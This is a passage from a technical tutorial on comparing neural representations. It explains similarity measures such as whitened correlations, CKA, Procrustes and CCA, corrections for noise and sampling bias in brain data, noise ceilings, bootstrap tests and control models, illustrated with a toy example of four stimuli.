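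Even a correlation of 0.25 adds up over a whole matrix. With *m* stimuli, the average of all the distances varies *m* times as much as most other aspects of the matrix. The plain cosine and Pearson formulas weight all these aspects equally, however unreliable they are.

Whitening removes the correlations before the comparison. Let *V* be the *n* × *n* matrix of covariances between the errors of the distances. The whitened cosine is

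*a*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*b* / √(*a*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*a* · *b*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*b*),

and the whitened Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each list's mean. Under the noise assumption above, *V* has the value 4 on its diagonal, 1 for two distances that share a stimulus and 0 for the rest, up to a constant factor that cancels.

For A and B, whitening raises the Pearson correlation from 0.77 to 0.87 but barely changes the cosine, which is 0.92. Whitening gives less weight to how remote each stimulus is from all the others, and A and B differ in this respect because the most remote stimulus is the truck in A and the cat in B. The whitened scores are unaffected by the same shifts and rescalings as the unwhitened ones.

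The evidence that whitening helps comes from simulations in which the correct model is known. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated three published fMRI experiments, two on finger movements and one on the 92 object images from the monkey–human study. Whitened scores identified the correct model much more often than plain ones, and in many cases almost as often as the best possible statistical test. The advantage grew with the number of stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* reports a similar ordering for brain data simulated from the layers of an image-recognition network. The whitened cosine separated the layers best, followed by the whitened Pearson correlation. The rank correlations did at least as well as the plain cosine and Pearson scores, despite their weaker assumptions.

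These results concern noisy measurements. When both systems are networks with noiseless activations, there is no measurement error for *V* to describe, so whitening is a choice about how to weight the matrix rather than a correction for that error.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment starts from products of patterns instead of distances. Let *X* be the table of activity patterns in one system, with a row for each stimulus, after subtracting each unit's average over stimuli. Let *Y* be the same for the other system. The kernel matrices *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ contain the product of every two patterns, and linear CKA is

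tr(*KL*) / √(tr(*K*²) · tr(*L*²)).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(*KL*) is what you get by multiplying *K* and *L* entry by entry and adding the products.

The squared distance between stimuli *i* and *j* is *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ, so a centred kernel matrix and a matrix of squared distances contain the same information. For A and B, linear CKA and the whitened cosine are both 504.56 / √(569.56 × 532.56) = 0.92. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that the two scores are always equal when the noise is independent and equally strong for all stimuli and the squared distances are not cross-validated. If some stimuli have noisier patterns than others, *V* changes and the scores differ. With cross-validated distances, the whitened cosine becomes a version of CKA without the bias from measurement noise.

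Linear CKA stays the same when either system is shifted, rotated or uniformly rescaled, but changes when a single unit is stretched. Directions with high variance dominate the score. This weighting makes sense if strong signals matter more to later stages, but it also means that a few outlier dimensions in a language model can determine the result.

### Shape distances and invertible maps

Another family of measures asks how closely one arrangement of points can be laid over the other. The Procrustes distance is the smallest remaining difference after the best rotation or reflection *Q*,

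min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖,

with columns of zeros added to the smaller system if the numbers of units differ. The Bures distance gives the same value directly from the kernels:

√(tr *K* + tr *L* − 2*F*), where *F* = tr[(*K*^½ *L K*^½)^½].

Both distances change if one system's activity doubles, so systems without a common unit need rescaling before they are compared. Dividing *F* by √(tr *K* · tr *L*) instead gives the Bures similarity, which does not depend on scale. For A and B it is 23.59/24.75 = 0.95. The distances obey the triangle inequality (the distance between two systems is never more than the sum of their distances to a third), which helps when sorting many networks into groups.

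Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive. It finds a weighted sum of units in each system such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common score is the mean of the squared correlations, which is 0.89 for A and B. Applying any invertible linear map to either system's units, such as stretching some and mixing others, leaves the score unchanged, which is appropriate if later stages could reweight the units freely. However, if both systems have at least *m* − 1 independently varying units for *m* stimuli, the score is 1 even if the systems are unrelated. The toy models are close to this limit because each has two varying units and there are four stimuli, which forces the first of the two correlations to be 1.

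The Riemannian distance between kernels *K* and *L* is √Σᵢ(log λᵢ)², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*⁻¹*L*. It also stays the same under an invertible linear map, but the map acts on the stimuli and must be the same for both systems. For example, replacing the dog and cat patterns in both systems with their sum and difference doesn't change the distance. This is useful when an experiment concerns contrasts between conditions and the choice of contrasts is arbitrary. Rescaling only one system does change the distance. The formula also needs invertible kernels, and centring alone makes a kernel non-invertible, so the researcher has to remove a dimension or add a small constant to the diagonal. A and B have no Riemannian distance without such a constant because each has only two varying units.

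### What a score implies about linear readouts

A linear readout is a weighted sum of a system's units. Later stages might use one to tell animals from vehicles. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several of these scores measure how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree.

Their argument starts with a target *z*, which assigns the desired output to each stimulus. In each system, the best weights *w* maximise the match between readout and target, minus a cost:

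*z*ᵀ*Xw*/*m* − ½*w*ᵀ*Gw*.

The matrix *G* determines what is penalized. If the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, the best readout of the first system is proportional to *Kz* and that of the second to *Lz*. Multiplying the two readouts stimulus by stimulus and summing gives a value proportional to *z*ᵀ*KLz*. Its average over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated between stimuli is proportional to tr(*KL*), the numerator of linear CKA. If the penalty depends instead on how active the readout is, the same argument leads to CCA.

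High CKA therefore means that the best readouts agree on average over arbitrary targets, but they can still disagree on a particular task, as the toy example shows. Its four stimuli can be divided into two pairs in three ways.

| Task | *z*ᵀ*KLz* | Correlation between the readouts of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| dog and cat against car and truck | 1,995.25 | 0.96 |
| dog and car against cat and truck | −27.25 | −0.85 |
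| dog and truck against cat and car | 50.25 | 0.91 |

On the second task, the two readouts are nearly opposite, even though CKA is 0.92. The three products add up to four times the numerator of CKA, and the division into animals and vehicles accounts for 99% of the total. CKA mostly reflects the distinctions that both systems represent strongly, so the systems can differ completely on a weakly represented distinction without lowering CKA much. A researcher interested in a specific task can compute *z*ᵀ*KLz* for it, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons with a definite hypothesis.

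The Procrustes distance is stricter. After suitable normalisation of both systems, write *P* for this distance, *D*² for the average squared difference between their readouts, and α and β for the traces of their kernels. Harvey and colleagues prove that

*P*⁴/*R* ≤ *D*² ≤ [2(α + β)*P*² − *P*⁴]/*R*,

where *R* is a measure of how many directions the difference between the kernels is spread over. When *P* is small, *D* must be small too. The reverse holds only if *R* is small. If the difference is spread thinly over many directions, the readouts can agree well on average while the shapes remain far apart.

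All of this concerns linear readouts. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead defines two representations as similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. By that definition, two layers are equivalent if each gives every input a distinct representation, regardless of their geometry or how hard the information is to read out.

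### Bias when stimuli are few and dimensions many

With few stimuli and many units, the usual formula for CKA gives high scores to unrelated systems. If two systems have *N* units each and every activation is independent random noise, their expected CKA over *m* stimuli is roughly *N*/(*N* + *m*). That is 0.91 with 1,000 units and 100 stimuli, but only 0.09 with 100 units and 1,000 stimuli. The high scores come from the diagonal of the kernel matrices. Each diagonal entry is the product of a pattern with itself, which is large in any system, whereas the products of unrelated patterns are mostly close to zero. Both kernels therefore look like the same diagonal matrix.

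The bias can affect a study's conclusions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that uncorrected CKA can make fMRI and MEG data appear about equally similar to many layers of a network when the corrected score shows that they are not. The paper recommends also scoring random data and data with shuffled stimuli, which should show how much of a score is unrelated to the stimuli.

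A standard correction, which Song and colleagues published in 2012, sets the diagonals to zero. With *K̃* and *L̃* for the resulting matrices and **1** for a column of ones, it replaces tr(*KL*) with

[tr(*K̃L̃*) + (**1**ᵀ*K̃***1**)(**1**ᵀ*L̃***1**)/((*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀ*K̃L̃***1**)/(*m* − 2)] / (*m*(*m* − 3)),

and makes the same replacement for tr(*K*²) and tr(*L*²) in the denominator.

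This is enough when the researcher has recorded every unit of interest, as is usual for a network layer. Electrodes sample only a few neurons from a region, which causes a second bias in the opposite direction. The terms tr(*K*²) and tr(*L*²) include products of each neuron with itself, which make the denominator too large and CKA too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) removes these products as well. It applies the corrected score to recordings from V1, V4 and IT, within and between animals, and reports reliable comparisons even from very few neurons.

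Neither correction makes CKA exactly unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance.

### Centered kernel distance

Xiong and colleagues instead study a distance for which an unbiased estimator does exist. The centered kernel distance (CKD) uses the same ingredients as CKA but subtracts where CKA divides. Write ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ for the average product of the two kernels' entries over all possible pairs of stimuli, with each kernel centred and divided by its number of units. Then

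CKD² = ⟨*K*, *K*⟩ + ⟨*L*, *L*⟩ − 2⟨*K*, *L*⟩.

Its estimator combines the corrections for stimuli and neurons described above. The main theorem concerns the estimator's variance, which for *m* stimuli and *N*₁ and *N*₂ recorded neurons is at most

*C*(CKD² · ε + ε²), with ε = 1/*m* + 1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂.

The rate at which this bound shrinks does not depend on the number of stimulus dimensions. This helps in experiments with natural images, because many other estimation problems need exponentially more data as the number of dimensions grows.

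By this formula, ε is 0.021 with 1,000 images and 100 neurons from each system. Doubling the images reduces it only to 0.0205, but doubling the neurons reduces it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of stimuli and neurons roughly equal, unless one is much cheaper to collect. The variance followed the predicted pattern in random networks, in networks trained on photographs and in recordings from V1, V4 and IT of two macaques.

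The bound gives the rate at which the error falls but not its size, because the paper leaves part of the constant *C* undetermined. For an actual error bar, Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling the stimuli and neurons, which becomes unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. They disclose that language models helped substantially with the mathematics, and say that they checked every derivation line by line and tested the bounds in simulations. A drawback of CKD is that doubling the activity of one system changes the distance even though the geometry keeps the same shape. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is generally better than CKA.

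### Matching the comparator to the question

The same two toy models score from 0.47 to 0.95 depending on the comparator, so a score means little without the name of its comparator, and scores from different comparators should not be ranked together. The table's third column lists the changes, besides shifts and rotations of the patterns, that do not affect the result.

| Question | Comparator | Also unchanged by | A and B |
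|---|---|---|---|
| Are the distances proportional, with a meaningful zero? | Cosine | rescaling | 0.92 |
| Do the distances follow a straight line, wherever zero lies? | Pearson | rescaling; a constant added to all distances | 0.77 |
| Are the distances in the same order? | Spearman's ρ, if no model predicts ties | any change that preserves the order | 0.66 |
| Are they in the same order, when some models predict ties? | ρₐ, or the slower τₐ | any change that preserves the order | 0.66 (τₐ: 0.47) |
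| Which model best fits noisy data with a meaningful zero? | Whitened cosine | rescaling | 0.92 |
| Which model best fits data in which noise inflates all distances equally? | Whitened Pearson | rescaling; a constant added to all distances | 0.87 |
| Do linear readouts with costly weights agree, on average over arbitrary targets? | Linear CKA, corrected for bias | rescaling | 0.92 (uncorrected) |
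| Can one arrangement be rotated onto the other? | Bures similarity, or Procrustes distance after rescaling | rescaling | 0.95 |
| Do the systems match if their units can be freely reweighted? | CCA, with many more stimuli than units | any invertible linear map of either system's units | 0.89 |
| Do they match however the conditions are combined into contrasts? | Riemannian distance | one invertible linear map of the stimuli, the same for both systems | undefined |
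| How far apart are two systems on a common scale, given few neurons and stimuli? | CKD | nothing further | not computed |

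## Handling noise in brain data and testing differences between models

A brain's response to the same photograph varies from one presentation to the next, and the measuring instrument adds more noise, whereas a trained network normally gives the same activity pattern every time. The noise in brain data distorts the dissimilarity matrix and makes every score uncertain, so a comparison with brain data needs both corrected distances and a statistical test of the differences between models.

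### Why noise makes distances too large

Suppose a region has *P* measurement channels, such as voxels or neurons, and every measured value is the true response plus independent noise with variance *s*. The difference between two measured patterns contains the noise of both, so its noise variance is 2*s* in each channel. Squaring makes every noise contribution positive, so the contributions add up across channels instead of cancelling. The expected squared distance is therefore

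true squared distance + 2*Ps*.

With 100 channels and *s* = 0.5, a true squared distance of 10 is measured on average as 110, and a true squared distance of 40 as 140. The second true value is four times the first, but its average measured value is only 27% larger. Averaging each pattern over ten repetitions would reduce the amount added by noise from 100 to 10.

Adding the same amount to every squared distance does little harm if the RDMs are compared with a Pearson or rank correlation, which ignores such a constant. But Diedrichsen and colleagues describe two common situations in which the amount added differs between pairs. One is when some stimuli have fewer usable trials than others, for example because the researcher excluded trials with wrong answers. If this doubles the noise variance of one stimulus to 1, noise adds 100 × (1 + 0.5) = 150 to each of its squared distances. A true squared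 distance of 10 is then measured as 160, which is more than the 140 measured for the pair with a true squared distance of 40, so the distances are in the wrong order.

The other situation is correlated noise, which fMRI produces when two stimuli always appear close together in time. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no true differences and gave neighbouring conditions (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4) a noise correlation of 0.15. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while a rival model grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The Pearson correlation favoured the first model in about 77% of the simulations. Subtracting one condition's pattern from another's cancels the noise they share, so neighbouring conditions looked more similar, as the first model predicted.

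### Prewhitening

Noise also differs between channels. Some voxels are noisier than others, and nearby voxels share much of their noise. Prewhitening rescales and recombines the channels so that the noise has the same variance in all of them and no correlation between them. If Σ is the matrix of noise variances and covariances, the researcher multiplies every pattern by Σ^(−½). The Euclidean distance between two prewhitened patterns is known as the Mahalanobis distance, and its square is

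(*x* − *y*) Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *y*)ᵀ.

For example, suppose two voxels each have a noise variance of 1, and their noise correlation is 0.8. The pattern differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared Euclidean distance of 2, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.1 and 10. Noise often moves both voxels in the same direction and rarely in opposite directions, so (1, −1) is much stronger evidence than (1, 1) that the region distinguishes the two stimuli. The Mahalanobis distance thus reflects how well a linear decoder could tell the stimuli apart.

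The researcher has to estimate Σ from the data. In fMRI, a regression first estimates the response to each stimulus from the recorded time series, and the residuals (what the regression leaves unexplained) serve as samples of the noise. A region of 316 voxels has 50,086 separate variances and covariances, often with fewer time points than voxels, in which case Σ has no inverse. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, recommend shrinking the estimate towards its own diagonal:

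*h* × (the variances alone) + (1 − *h*) × (the full estimate).

They say that values of *h* around 0.4 usually work well for fMRI, and other methods choose *h* from the data.

A simpler option is to divide each channel by the standard deviation of its noise and ignore the correlations. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt and colleagues compared these options on recordings from mouse visual cortex. Dividing by the standard deviation clearly improved their ability to tell brain areas apart, and using the shrunken covariances as well improved it slightly more.

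Spike counts need different treatment because a neuron's firing becomes more variable as it gets stronger. Taking the square root of each count roughly evens out the variability. It also gives a rise from 1 to 4 spikes the same weight as a rise from 100 to 121.

### Cross-validated distances

Prewhitening does not remove the inflation, because noise with a variance of 1 in every channel still adds 2*P* to each squared distance. The inflation comes from multiplying a noisy difference by itself. Cross-validation avoids this by multiplying differences from independent parts of the data. In fMRI these parts are usually runs, separate periods of scanning. If **δ**ₘ is the measured difference between two stimuli in run *m*, and there are *M* runs, the cross-validated squared distance is

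[1/(*M*(*M* − 1))] Σ **δ**ₘ · **δ**ₙ, summed over all *m* ≠ *n*.

Each **δ** is the true difference plus noise. The noise in one run is independent of the noise in another, so the products involving noise average to zero and only the true squared distance remains. With prewhitened patterns, this estimate is called the crossnobis distance, short for "cross-validated Mahalanobis". Researchers often divide it by *P* to compare regions of different sizes.

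The two factors in each product must come from different runs. The blood response that fMRI measures lasts up to 30 seconds, so responses to successive stimuli overlap and their errors within a run are not independent. In Diedrichsen and colleagues' simulation with correlated noise, cross-validated distances removed the bias, and each model won exactly half the time.

A cross-validated distance can be negative, although no true squared distance is. Suppose two stimuli evoke the same true pattern in two voxels, and noise alone produces a difference of (1, −2) in the first run and (1, 1) in the second. The ordinary squared distance, computed from the average difference of (1, −0.5), is 1.25. The cross-validated distance is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1. Researchers should keep negative values because replacing them with zero brings the bias back. If the true distance is zero and four estimates are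 −3, −1, 1 and 3, their mean is correctly zero, but replacing the negative ones with zero would raise it to 1. The exception is when researchers plot the geometry with a method that accepts only non-negative distances.

The price of removing the bias is a larger random error, because the estimate no longer uses the products of each run with itself. For independent, normally distributed noise with variance *s* per run and a true squared distance *D*, the variance of the estimate is

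8*Ds*/*M* + 8*Ps*²/(*M*(*M* − 1)).

For the ordinary distance, the last denominator is *M*² instead. The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, with 100 channels, *s* = 0.5 and a true squared distance of 10.

| Runs | Ordinary distance: mean (standard deviation) | Cross-validated distance: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 (8.4) | 10 (11.0) |
| 5 | 30 (4.0) | 10 (4.2) |
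| 10 | 20 (2.4) | 10 (2.5) |

Cross-validation reduces precision very little with ten runs, but noticeably with two. With only two runs, ordinary distances with a Pearson correlation may separate models better if the noise is equal and independent across stimuli. Cross-validation across repetitions is impossible when each stimulus is shown only once.

### Correlation distance and weak responses

Correlation distance can be large even when a region responds to neither of two stimuli. Both measured patterns are then pure noise, so their correlation is close to zero and their correlation distance is close to 1, as large as for two strong but unrelated patterns. The crossnobis distance would be zero on average, as it should be.

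Weak responses cause a milder version of the same error. Suppose two stimuli evoke the same pattern, with variance *v* across voxels. Independent noise of variance *s* in each measurement reduces the expected correlation from 1 to about *v*/(*v* + *s*). With *s* = 0.5, the correlation distance is about 0.1 if *v* is 4.5 but 0.5 if *v* is 0.5. A researcher might conclude that the region distinguishes a pair of stimuli that evokes weak responses better than a pair that evokes strong ones, although it distinguishes neither pair.

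### What voxels average away

Even without noise, a voxel's signal reflects only the pooled activity of the neurons inside it. Suppose four neurons respond to stimulus A with (1, 0, 1, 0), to B with (0, 1, 0, 1) and to C with (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance is 4 between A and B and 2 between A and C. If one voxel averages the first two neurons and another averages the last two, A and B both give (0.5, 0.5) and C gives (1, 1), so the distance between A and B, which was the largest, falls to zero.

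Cross-validation cannot recover these lost differences, so the researcher should instead apply similar averaging to the model. The effect on the model's matrix is easy to calculate if each voxel weights the model's features at random. Let *d*ₖ be the difference between two stimuli in feature *k*, and let the weights be independent, with mean μ and variance *v*. The expected squared difference in a voxel is

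*v* Σₖ*d*ₖ² + μ²(Σₖ*d*ₖ)².

The first sum is the ordinary squared distance over separate features, and the second is the squared difference in the features' total. For weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, *v* is 1/12 and μ² is 1/4, so the total counts three times as much as the separate features.

To test how voxel averaging affects model comparison, Schütt and colleagues simulated fMRI data from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and tried to identify which layer had generated the data. Each simulated voxel averaged nearby units in one layer, with random weights for the features. Analyses that ignored the averaging, either over space or over features, systematically picked the wrong layer. Analyses that allowed for several possible voxel sizes did much better, even when the true size was not specified. A layer's poor fit to fMRI data may therefore come from wrong assumptions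 about the voxels.

### What a small sample of neurons misses

Recording only a few of a region's neurons lowers CKA. The method by Chun and colleagues, described in the previous section, corrects a single score for this. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) examines which parts of the geometry are preserved when few neurons are recorded.

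The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are independent patterns of variation across the stimuli, and each one's eigenvalue gives its strength. In a small sample of neurons, the strongest eigenvectors stay close to those of the whole population, while the weaker ones mix with one another until they hardly resemble the originals. This mixing lowers both CCA and CKA. Adding neurons improves the estimates of the strongest eigenvectors much more than adding stimuli does.

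Recording from too few neurons can reverse the ranking of two models. Kang and colleagues built a simulated brain and two models, with 200 stimuli. Model 1 shared mainly the brain's three strongest eigenvectors, and model 2 shared mainly the next three. Model 2 had the higher CCA score when they used the full population, but model 1 scored higher when they sampled only 30 neurons.

Their correction assumes that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, with the *i*-th proportional to *i*^(−1−*a*), and first estimates *a* from the recorded neurons. It then calculates how much sampling should have mixed the eigenvectors. Finally, it searches for the population overlaps between brain and model that best explain the measured overlaps. In simulations with two identical populations, whose true score is 1, the corrected score was close to 1 even with about 20 neurons.

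Kang and colleagues also used 20 of 103 neurons recorded in V2, the visual area after V1. The correction raised the score of every model they tested and changed the ranking of some. The increase agrees with the theory, but the corrected scores are hard to check because nobody knows the scores for all of V2. The correction also relies on the assumptions that the power law holds and that averaging repeated trials removed most of the measurement noise.

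### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not score 1 against brain data, because each subject's matrix is noisy and there are real differences between subjects. The noise ceiling estimates the best score a model could reach given both, with a lower and an upper bound.

The upper bound is the highest average score that any single matrix can reach against the subjects' matrices, so no model that predicts the same matrix for every subject can exceed it. With the Pearson correlation, the researcher finds this best matrix by rescaling each subject's matrix to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then averaging them. With the cosine, the researcher scales each matrix to length 1 before averaging. The bound overestimates the true model's score because the best matrix also fits the noise of the subjects it is scored on.

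To compute the lower bound, the researcher leaves out one subject, finds the matrix that best fits the others, and scores it against the subject left out. The researcher repeats this for every subject and averages the scores. This average tends to be lower than the true model's score, because noise and individual differences among the remaining subjects make the matrix an imperfect estimate of the true model's matrix.

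The gap between the bounds shrinks as the number of subjects grows. Suppose that all subjects share one true matrix, that their noise is independent, and that the matrices of any two subjects correlate at *r*. The true matrix would then correlate with each subject's at √*r*. With *S* subjects, the bounds are

upper: √[(1 + (*S* − 1)*r*)/*S*]

lower: *r* / √[(1 + (*S* − 2)*r*)/(*S* − 1)].

For *r* = 0.25, the true model scores 0.5, and the bounds are as follows.

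| Subjects | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

A model with a score of 0.45 would therefore lie well within the noise ceiling's range in a study with four subjects but clearly below it in a study with a hundred. A model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong in ways these data cannot reveal. If the lower bound is not reliably above zero, the subjects share no detectable geometry, and ranking models on such data is pointless.

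The ceiling also reflects anything else that the subjects' matrices share. If every subject saw the stimuli in the same order, correlated noise could distort all of their ordinary distances in the same way and raise both bounds. A model that matched the brain's true geometry would then fall short of the ceiling because it didn't reproduce the shared distortion.

### Generalising to new subjects or new stimuli

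Suppose model A scores 0.30 and model B scores 0.27. Whether the difference is significant depends on which changes to the experiment the conclusion should hold under.

To generalise to new subjects, the researcher computes the difference between the two models' scores for each subject and applies a *t*-test to these differences. The result holds only for the stimuli in the experiment, which is enough if they cover every case of interest, as in a study of how the brain represents movements of the five fingers. A study of two macaques, by contrast, has too few animals to support conclusions about macaques in general.

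Vision researchers usually want to draw conclusions about images beyond those in the experiment. They cannot run a *t*-test over stimuli because a single stimulus has no score of its own, only distances to other stimuli. They can instead use a bootstrap, which means randomly drawing a new set of the same size from the original stimuli, with replacement, recomputing the scores, and repeating this many times. The variance of these scores estimates how much they would vary with new stimuli. Some stimuli appear more than once in a resampled set, and researchers must leave out the distance between a stimulus and its own copy because it is zero in every matrix and would improve every model's score.

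Schütt and colleagues show that a test can produce many false positives if it ignores the choice of stimuli. They simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with a smaller random selection. One model usually fits such a selection slightly better by chance. When tests accounted only for variation between subjects, this chance difference was more likely to come out as significant as the number of subjects grew. This happened because adding subjects made the difference for those particular stimuli more certain, but gave no information about other stimuli. With 40 subjects, the tests produced false positives in up to 60% of the experiments, against an intended rate of 5%.

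### Why the two-factor bootstrap needs a correction

The two-factor bootstrap resamples subjects and stimuli together to estimate how much a result would vary with new subjects and new stimuli. It overestimates this variance because it counts measurement noise three times.

The variance of a score difference can be divided into parts due to the choice of stimuli, the choice of subjects, and noise, which here includes any tendency of particular subjects to respond differently to particular stimuli. Resampling only the stimuli also changes which noisy measurements enter the score, so the resulting variance includes the noise part as well as the stimulus part. Similarly, resampling only the subjects gives a variance that includes the subject part and the noise part. Resampling both counts the noise part three times, once from resampling stimuli, once from resampling subjects, and once more from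 doing both together.

Schütt and colleagues correct this by running all three bootstraps and combining the results:

corrected variance = 2 × (stimulus-only variance + subject-only variance) − two-factor variance.

For example, let the true parts be 4 for stimuli, 3 for subjects and 2 for noise, so the correct total is 9.

| Bootstrap | What it contains | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli only | 4 + 2 | 6 |
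| Subjects only | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| Both, uncorrected | 4 + 3 + 3 × 2 | 13 |
| Both, corrected | 2 × (6 + 5) − 13 | 9 |

The uncorrected test doesn't produce too many false positives, but it has less power to detect real differences. In the same arbitrary units, a difference of 6.5 between two models gives *t* = 6.5/√13 = 1.8 without the correction and 6.5/√9 = 2.2 with it. With 20 subjects and at least as many stimuli, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 2.1, so the difference is significant only with the correction.

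The formula is approximate, and the exact version includes small adjustments for the numbers of subjects and stimuli. Because the three variances are estimates, combining them could give a negative value. Schütt and colleagues therefore keep the corrected value between the larger of the two one-factor variances and the uncorrected two-factor variance.

They also prefer a *t*-test with the bootstrap variance to reading significance directly from the bootstrap scores. If a study has only five subjects and a model's score is positive in all of them, every resampled average is positive too, so the direct method would call the result significant at any level, however strict.

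### Models with fitted weights

Everything so far applies to models that predict one fixed matrix, but some have adjustable parts, such as the voxel size or the weight of each group of features. For squared Euclidean distances, multiplying a group of features by *w* multiplies its matrix by *w*², so the model's prediction is a sum of the groups' matrices with non-negative weights. Fitting these weights to the brain data lets the model match some of the noise, which gives an unfair advantage to models with more weights.

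The remedy is again cross-validation, this time across stimuli and subjects rather than runs. The researcher fits the weights using one set of stimuli in one set of subjects, then scores the model on other stimuli in other subjects. Every model then has to predict data that did not influence its weights, so fixed and flexible models can be compared fairly. The researcher must estimate the noise ceiling on the same test sets.

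Splitting the stimuli discards many distances, because a pair contributes to the score only if both of its stimuli are in the same test set. With 40 stimuli in five test sets of eight, only 140 of the 780 pairs contribute. The score therefore depends on how the stimuli are split, which inflates the bootstrap variance. Averaging over every possible split would solve this but would take too long.

Schütt and colleagues use two random splits for each bootstrap sample and calculate what the variance would be without the amount added by splitting. If the variance is 10 with one split and 8 when two splits are averaged, splitting adds 4 to the first figure and 2 to the second, so the variance without it is 6. They advise using any further computing time for more bootstrap samples, since two splits are enough.

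This method refits each model thousands of times, so it suits models with a modest number of weights. A model with thousands of weights needs a separate set of brain data for fitting, and any conclusion then also depends on that set.

### Testing many models at once

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Forty models form 40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs. If all forty were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 39 significant differences on average.

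The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/780, or about 0.00006. It keeps the chance of any false positives below 5%, but it misses many real differences. A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The rsatoolbox library offers both corrections for comparisons between models. It doesn't correct for repeating the analysis at many time points or brain locations, so researchers who do this also need other software.

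Researchers can also test each model's score against zero, but even a poor model usually has a positive score, because images that are physically very similar tend to be close together in almost any visual representation. Comparisons with other models and with the noise ceiling are more informative.

### Testing the methods on data with a known answer

Schütt and colleagues checked these methods in four settings where they knew the correct answer or had a good substitute for it. The first used simple random data, and only there could they make two different models exactly equally good and so measure how often a comparison of two models gives a false positive. The false-positive rate stayed within the 5% limit as long as the tests accounted for every factor that varied. One exception was the bootstrap over subjects, which produced too many false positives with fewer than 20 subjects, so an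 ordinary *t*-test is better for samples that small.

The second test used the simulated fMRI data from AlexNet, with 100 datasets for each of 3,000 combinations of settings. The bootstrap variances were accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. With the corrected two-factor bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3% of the simulations. The rate was this low partly because the layers are so different, and Schütt and colleagues acknowledge that it would be higher for models that were harder to tell apart.

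The third used real fMRI data from five people who had each seen 50 photographs 35 times. Schütt and colleagues treated each brain area's average matrix over all the data as the truth, drew smaller datasets from one area at a time, and tested whether the analysis could identify which area each came from. It did so reliably with about 30 or more stimuli and 16 or more runs. Five people were too few to test whether results generalise to new subjects.

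The fourth used calcium imaging recordings from six visual areas of mice and resampled subjects, stimuli, repetitions and neurons. Calcium imaging measures the activity of individual neurons through fluorescence. The corrected bootstrap estimated the variance correctly with 40 or more stimuli and slightly overestimated it with fewer, while the uncorrected bootstrap overestimated it substantially.

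These results also help with planning an experiment. More subjects, stimuli, repetitions or neurons all made it easier to tell models apart, but the largest gain came from increasing whichever factor contributed the most variation. In the AlexNet simulations, scores varied more between stimuli than between subjects, so adding stimuli helped more than adding subjects. When the distances are cross-validated, extra repetitions also reduce the precision lost to cross-validation.

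## Choosing the comparison models

To find out why two systems agree, the researcher runs comparison models through the same analysis, choosing them so that each has some of the possible causes of the agreement and lacks others. These models are needed because the noise ceiling only estimates how high a score could be, and a significance test only shows whether one model outscores another.

### Why one score is not enough

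The squared distances in toy models A and B correlate at 0.77, but that alone doesn't show that the two models represent dogs, cats, cars and trucks in much the same way. We can test this with model C, which contains only the distinction between animals and vehicles. Its distances are 0 within a category and 1 between categories, so its matrix is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 for dog–cat, dog–car, dog–truck, cat–car, cat–truck and car–truck.

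The squared deviations of these values from their mean sum to 4/3. Multiplying C's deviations by those of A and adding the products gives 28, and B happens to give 28 as well. The correlations are therefore

C with A: 28 / √(873.5 × 4/3) = 0.82

C with B: 28 / √(721.5 × 4/3) = 0.90.

C agrees with A and with B better than they agree with each other, although nothing in C distinguishes a dog from a cat.

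A partial correlation measures how much A and B agree once the part that each shares with C is gone. Writing *r* for the ordinary correlations, it is

(*r*_AB − *r*_AC *r*_BC) / √[(1 − *r*_AC²)(1 − *r*_BC²)] = (0.773 − 0.741) / √(0.327 × 0.185) = 0.13.

A and B would have a correlation of 0.741 if they shared nothing beyond C. The same result comes from subtracting the average distance within categories (2.5 in both models) from the within-category entries and the average distance between categories (23.5 in both) from the between-category entries, then correlating what is left.

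| Pair | Left over in A | Left over in B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 |
| dog–car | −5.5 | −6.5 | 35.75 |
| dog–truck | 10.5 | −3.5 | −36.75 |
| cat–car | −10.5 | 1.5 | −15.75 |
| cat–truck | 5.5 | 8.5 | 46.75 |
| car–truck | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.25 |

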